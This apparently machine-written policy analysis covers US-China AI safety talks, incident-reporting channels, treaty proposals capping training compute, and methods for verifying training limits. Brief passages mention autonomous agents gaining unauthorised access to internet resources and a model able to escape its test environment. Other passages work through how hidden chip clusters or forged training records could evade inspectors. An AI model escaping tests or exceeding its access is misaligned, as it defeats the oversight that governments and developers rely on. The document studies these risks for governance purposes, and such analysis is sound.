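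The United States and China agreed to create a channel before there were any public rules for using it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for and what each side would tell the other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents.

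Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. An unwritten understanding can still influence military planners, but neither side can point to a text if they later disagree about what counts as "major".

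It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article from 24 November 2026, described it as due that month. The leaders had discussed AI in Shenzhen, so either government could count that meeting as the promised exchange.

### What an incident channel would need

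*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the most detailed description of what Chinese negotiators wanted. According to the commentary, the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk and as serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. A state that hid an incident would therefore face some agreed consequence, which a hotline alone would not provide.

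Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring frontier developers to do this, and California's law may not have covered even the Hugging Face break-in. An American official who wanted to warn Beijing might therefore have no information to share.

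Delays also add up. If a future federal law gave developers 72 hours to report and officials took another day to check it, China would receive the warning four days after the developer noticed the incident. The developer may also notice late, as OpenAI did in the Australian Medicare case. An agreement could at least shorten the reporting delay by letting a developer warn the victim directly while it informs its own government.

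A warning must also be believable. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that AI agents inside the other's infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered a real cyberattack could claim that an experiment had gone wrong. A government making that claim honestly would need to support it with evidence such as the agents' instructions and logs of their actions, which might contain secrets. The two governments could agree in advance on a small set of records to share, such as the time the activity began, the addresses it came from and the command that stopped it.

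### Institutes, the United Nations and Europe

National AI institutes already share some evaluation methods. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes in November 2024, without China. That year, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release. Joint tests let each institute see where the other's methods fail, without requiring either country to change its law.

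Mutual recognition would go further, because one country would accept another's assessment in place of its own. This would save scarce evaluators' time, and it could have helped the EU during its months-long wait for access to Mythos. But a mistake by the institute that did the assessment would affect every country that relied on it. Countries would therefore need to agree on minimum conditions for each test and a right to repeat it if new evidence appeared.

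The UN process includes more countries but has less technical detail. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and the dialogue cannot impose rules on states or companies. Both could still help governments agree on basic facts, which was an early step in climate negotiations.

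Europe has some binding law on AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in 2024 and binds the states that ratify it once it is in force. But it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, lets states exclude national security, and sets no limit on training. The EU's AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe but not other governments. The EU has reportedly shown interest in a global agreement after the US midterm elections.

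American politics would make a formal treaty difficult. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Democrats will have 56, so even if they all agreed they would need 11 Republicans. A president can make some international agreements without that vote, but a later president can usually abandon them just as easily. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

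### A treaty that pauses development if risks are too high

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, under which development could continue until evaluators found the risk unacceptable. Any model above an agreed compute threshold would need rigorous oversight, including audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and have authority to pause development.

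Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and the treaty threshold is 10^26. Before and during the run, auditors would check whether thieves could steal the weights, whether managers could overrule safety staff, and what the partly trained model could do. If the model seemed able to escape its test environment and nobody could fix this, the institutes could stop the run. They could let the run resume once the developer had shown that its safeguards worked.

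This design builds on existing organisations and does not block a model that passes its audits. However, most of today's institutes advise and test but cannot order a company to stop, so each state would have to give them that power in its own law. The treaty would also need a rule for when institutes disagree. If the developer's home institute could veto a pause, the treaty might add little to national regulation. Without that veto, foreign officials could stop an American or Chinese company's most valuable project, which either government would find hard to accept.

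The design also depends heavily on evaluations, which are much more reliable at showing that a dangerous ability exists than that it is absent. Institutes might act too late if they waited for clear proof of danger before pausing a run, but they would pause very often if they did so whenever they were uncertain.

### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would avoid much of this problem by banning large training runs in advance. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China and halt dangerous advances until development could proceed safely. People could keep using safe, current AI applications.

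The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be allowed under oversight, and smaller ones would be largely unregulated. Additional training of an existing model would be capped at 10^23. The main limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, so it would rule out new versions of today's frontier models and many weaker ones.

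The coalition would also register clusters of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and keep them in facilities it could monitor. At about $30,000 per chip, 16 H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rule would reach many universities and small companies as well as large data centres. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, of which a training run might use 40%. The time that 16 of them need to reach the limit is therefore

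10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

A single cluster just small enough to escape registration is therefore not much use for breaking the rule. But someone who could link 100 such clusters without losing efficiency could break it in only about 18 days. The coalition would have to watch for groups acting together, and track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly assemble a larger cluster.

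Governments would make the coalition's main decisions through a council, and a technical body would run the verification. The draft would also stop research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to check. This would include research on better training methods, which let a developer get more from each computing operation, and on ways to train one model across many distant clusters, which would be harder to detect because inspectors look for large concentrations of chips.

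The research ban seems much harder to enforce than the compute limit, because inspectors can count chips, while a researcher can develop an algorithm with a notebook and a few legal computers. Scher and colleagues rely on legal prohibitions and several forms of verification. Depending on how officials drew the line, the ban could also stop useful work, such as making a medical model cheaper to train. But without the ban, a fixed compute limit would gradually allow more dangerous models.

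| | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Normal state of affairs | Development continues under audit | Large training runs stop |
| Role of compute | A threshold for audits | A ban above 10^24 operations |
| What changes the rule | Evidence of unacceptable risk leads to a pause | Evidence that development is safe could end the halt |
| Who would run it | A network of AI safety institutes | A coalition led by the United States and China |
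| Hardest thing to check | Whether a model is dangerous | Whether secret training or research is under way |

The choice between the MIRI draft and the conditional treaty depends mainly on how much a government trusts tests and how bad it thinks an undetected failure would be. The MIRI draft would give up many benefits for little extra safety if good tests exist and most failures are reversible. But if one failure could end in human extinction and nobody can test for it, the conditional treaty relies too heavily on auditors. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

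### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Verification would begin with each country declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and any training runs that the agreement covers. Declarations prove little on their own, but inspectors can check them, and a country that omits a site has broken the agreement even if nobody can show what it did there.

Inspectors would then compare the lists with supply-chain records. If factories had made a million advanced chips and governments could account for only 985,000, inspectors would look for the other 15,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so records from those suppliers could also reveal a hidden site. A government that wanted to cheat would have to conceal all of these purchases.

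The coalition would also need to know where chips are. A chip could contain a secret key and use it to sign a reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Several servers could narrow down the location. This method would fail if someone extracted the key and put it in another device. It also cannot show what the chip is computing.

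Inspectors could jointly monitor the gates through which chips enter and leave declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years, and the START nuclear arms treaty provides a precedent. Cameras inside could record anyone removing, adding or modifying chips. Energy use might help inspectors estimate a site's capacity, but this is difficult if the site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary ones.

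Other methods are meant to find undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests infrared and other satellite images, public information about construction, and inspections of suspicious buildings. Inspectors could also check a data centre's design for hidden rooms, as they do at nuclear plants. Satellites are most useful for finding large sites. A gigawatt data centre needs heavy power lines and cooling equipment, while a few thousand chips could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

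### Checking a training run

Counting chips does not show whether their owner used them legally. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check the training itself. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector could later retrieve. The developer would keep enough information about every training run to prove how the run had produced those weights. Inspectors would also monitor the chip supply so that nobody could amass a large number of untracked chips.

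Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10^23 operations, below the MIRI limit. An inspector retrieves snapshots from randomly chosen chips and asks the developer to match each one to a declared run. The inspector then repeats a short part of that run with the same data and settings, and checks whether the weights change as recorded. If a snapshot fits no declared run, the developer may have trained a secret model. If the chips performed far more operations than the records show, the developer has to explain the rest.

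Random checks can be effective without covering everything. If a secret run uses 2% of the chips in a data centre and an inspector examines 150 at random, the chance of including at least one of them is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

Inspectors would still miss the run if the snapshots never captured it or the developer could forge a convincing record. Chips also round numbers slightly differently, so repeating an honest training run may not produce exactly the same weights. Inspectors therefore need a tolerance that allows for these differences without letting cheating pass. The proposal reduces the task to narrower technical problems, including how to prove a training history, and does not claim to have solved them all.

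Shavit designed the system to keep models, data and training settings confidential, and it would not affect consumer devices. But it dates from 2023, before reinforcement learning took a large share of training compute. A training run now often alternates between generating answers and updating weights, and generating answers looks much like serving customers. An agreement would have to require developers to record both activities so that inspectors could count all the compute in a run.

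| Method | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Declarations, cameras and monitored gates | Arms-control inspectors have used them for nuclear weapons and materials |
| Satellite images | Useful now for finding large data centres, but not for seeing what they compute |
| Chip location | Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify it |
| Weight snapshots and proof of training | A research proposal |
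| Checks on banned AI research | A treaty proposal |

No government has yet relied on these methods to enforce an AI training limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that many of the technologies it considers still need to be built or stress-tested. A useful next step would be a trial at two data centres, one in each country, with a team that tried to hide a training run. If the inspectors missed it, both governments would find out before they relied on the system for their security.

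### Chip controls before any agreement

The United States already restricts who can buy advanced chips, but to stay ahead of China, not to verify an agreement. In December 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report, from licensing records, that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few.

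Companies that cannot buy restricted chips may still be able to rent access to them. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from using restricted chips in overseas data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that it took effect on 19 November. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so an American cloud provider could still ship chips to Malaysia without this licence. The rule's effect therefore partly depends on how carefully such providers check their customers.

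Members of Congress want to add further chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues list provisions under discussion from four bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. House leaders of both parties supported including chip restrictions in the final bill, but none of these provisions had become law by 1 December.

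Location records from such a law could later help inspectors check compliance with an international agreement. The controls also let the United States offer to allow more chip sales in return for inspections. But China opposed the November rule and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics. It may see location checks on American chips as another way to contain its industry, particularly if it doesn't have the same right to check chips in the United States.

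Strict controls may also make later verification harder. If they push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, American sales records will cover a smaller share of China's computing capacity. Trump said after Shenzhen that China would make chips itself if the United States did not sell them. An effective agreement would therefore have to give inspectors access to production records in Chinese factories as well as at Nvidia and its suppliers.

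When the new chip rule was only three days old, Xi called in Shenzhen for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two governments may be able to keep safety talks separate from chip disputes, but their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, an incident channel would probably be easier to preserve than inspections.

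### What nuclear safeguards can and cannot teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. A country declares its material and facilities. Inspectors measure the material, place seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the country's records. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so it designs its checks to detect the loss of that amount.

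AI inspectors could copy much of this routine by sealing unused chips, installing cameras and investigating differences between records and stocks. They could also learn from the IAEA's failure in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency later gained wider rights to information and access through an additional agreement that states can choose to join. An AI agreement would need similar rights from the start, because the most dangerous project may be at an undeclared site.

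AI chips are easier to trace than uranium in one respect. Many countries have uranium deposits, but very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and those companies depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Tracing would become harder as more countries learned to make competitive chips.

In other respects, AI is harder to control than nuclear material. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given ability, while the physics of plutonium does not change. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a run of 10^24 operations could after a little over four years do what once took 10^26. A thief can also copy model weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. Chips have far more ordinary uses than weapons-grade material, so constant checks would disrupt many more businesses.

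The greatest difference is political. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards in countries without nuclear weapons but not in the five recognised nuclear powers, whereas an AI agreement would have to begin with inspections in the two leading powers, the United States and China. Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for this, because both sides admitted inspectors to sensitive military sites. However, those inspectors counted missiles, while AI inspectors would need to know what was running on a company's computers.

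### Secret projects and efficient models

A country could join an agreement and still hide a small cluster of chips. Suppose 1% of the 880,000 chips approved for China disappeared from the records, and that each could perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. These 8,800 chips would need about 3.3 days to reach 10^24 operations, 330 days to reach 10^26, and nine years to reach 10^27. They would use around 12 megawatts, much less than the large data centres that satellites can easily find.

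By these figures, a very small loss of chips is enough to break a cap of 10^24, so preventing every violation looks almost impossible. But a secret run just above that cap would produce a model much weaker than today's best, unless training methods had improved greatly. A low cap therefore leaves a margin for imperfect inspections. A cap near the frontier would let companies do more useful work, but inspectors would have to catch almost the first violation.

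Greater efficiency would reduce this margin every year, and distillation could reduce it faster if the cheat already had a strong model to copy. The coalition could lower the cap over time, but this would gradually ban ordinary research. It could instead enforce a research ban, which would bring the problems of secrecy and overreach described above. Neither option seems satisfactory over decades, so a compute cap is more plausible as a way to gain time for safety research than as a permanent solution.

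### Spying and concentrated power

Inspections also give rivals a chance to spy. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather information for their own purposes, which damaged the inspectors' reputation. Chinese officials could reasonably worry about similar spying in their data centres, and Anthropic or OpenAI would not want Chinese inspectors near their model weights. Repeating parts of a training run in a sealed facility that both sides had examined would reduce the risk. Each side could also check the inspectors' equipment before it entered and let only agreed results leave.

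Better protection for secrets usually gives inspectors less evidence. If they receive only a yes or no from a machine, a hidden flaw in it could mislead them every time. Inspectors who can read the code and data would be harder to deceive but would learn much more than the agreement requires. It therefore makes sense to begin with information that reveals few secrets, such as chip counts, and add deeper checks once both sides have tested them.

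A body that decides who may train a model would have great power. The United States and China could use the MIRI coalition to preserve their lead and deny advanced models to everyone else. Governments might also turn chip monitoring against domestic critics, since the same controls that block a dangerous training run could cut off a newspaper or an opposition party. The agreement could limit these powers by restricting checks to large clusters, requiring published rules for approving training runs, and letting states and companies challenge decisions before an independent panel. Smaller countries would probably also want votes on the thresholds and guaranteed access to the benefits of permitted AI.

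Such limits could also keep the coalition from responding quickly to a new training method if every decision needed the consent of a hundred governments. The coalition might let a small technical body tighten a threshold for 90 days and require a wider vote to keep the tighter threshold after that. This would be similar to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, but there would be no higher court that every state already accepts.

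### Withdrawal

Countries can leave international agreements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. A country that left an AI agreement could move much faster, because its data centres would already exist. With a million chips at the rate used above, it could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in three months, 30 times the threshold in the American bills.

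A longer notice period would help only if the country respected it. Members could also keep many of the chips in other countries, or build in a lock so that the chips ran only with approval from several governments. But the lock would let a government's rivals switch off part of its economy, and a technical fault or political dispute could do the same. A government would probably accept such a lock only for the largest clusters, if at all.

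The members could instead agree in advance how they would respond if a country left. They might stop selling it chips and manufacturing equipment, deny it access to their models, and resume their own development if it started a banned training run. Those threats would deter the United States or China much less than they would deter a country that depends on imported chips. An agreement between those two would last only as long as each government preferred mutual restraint to a race.
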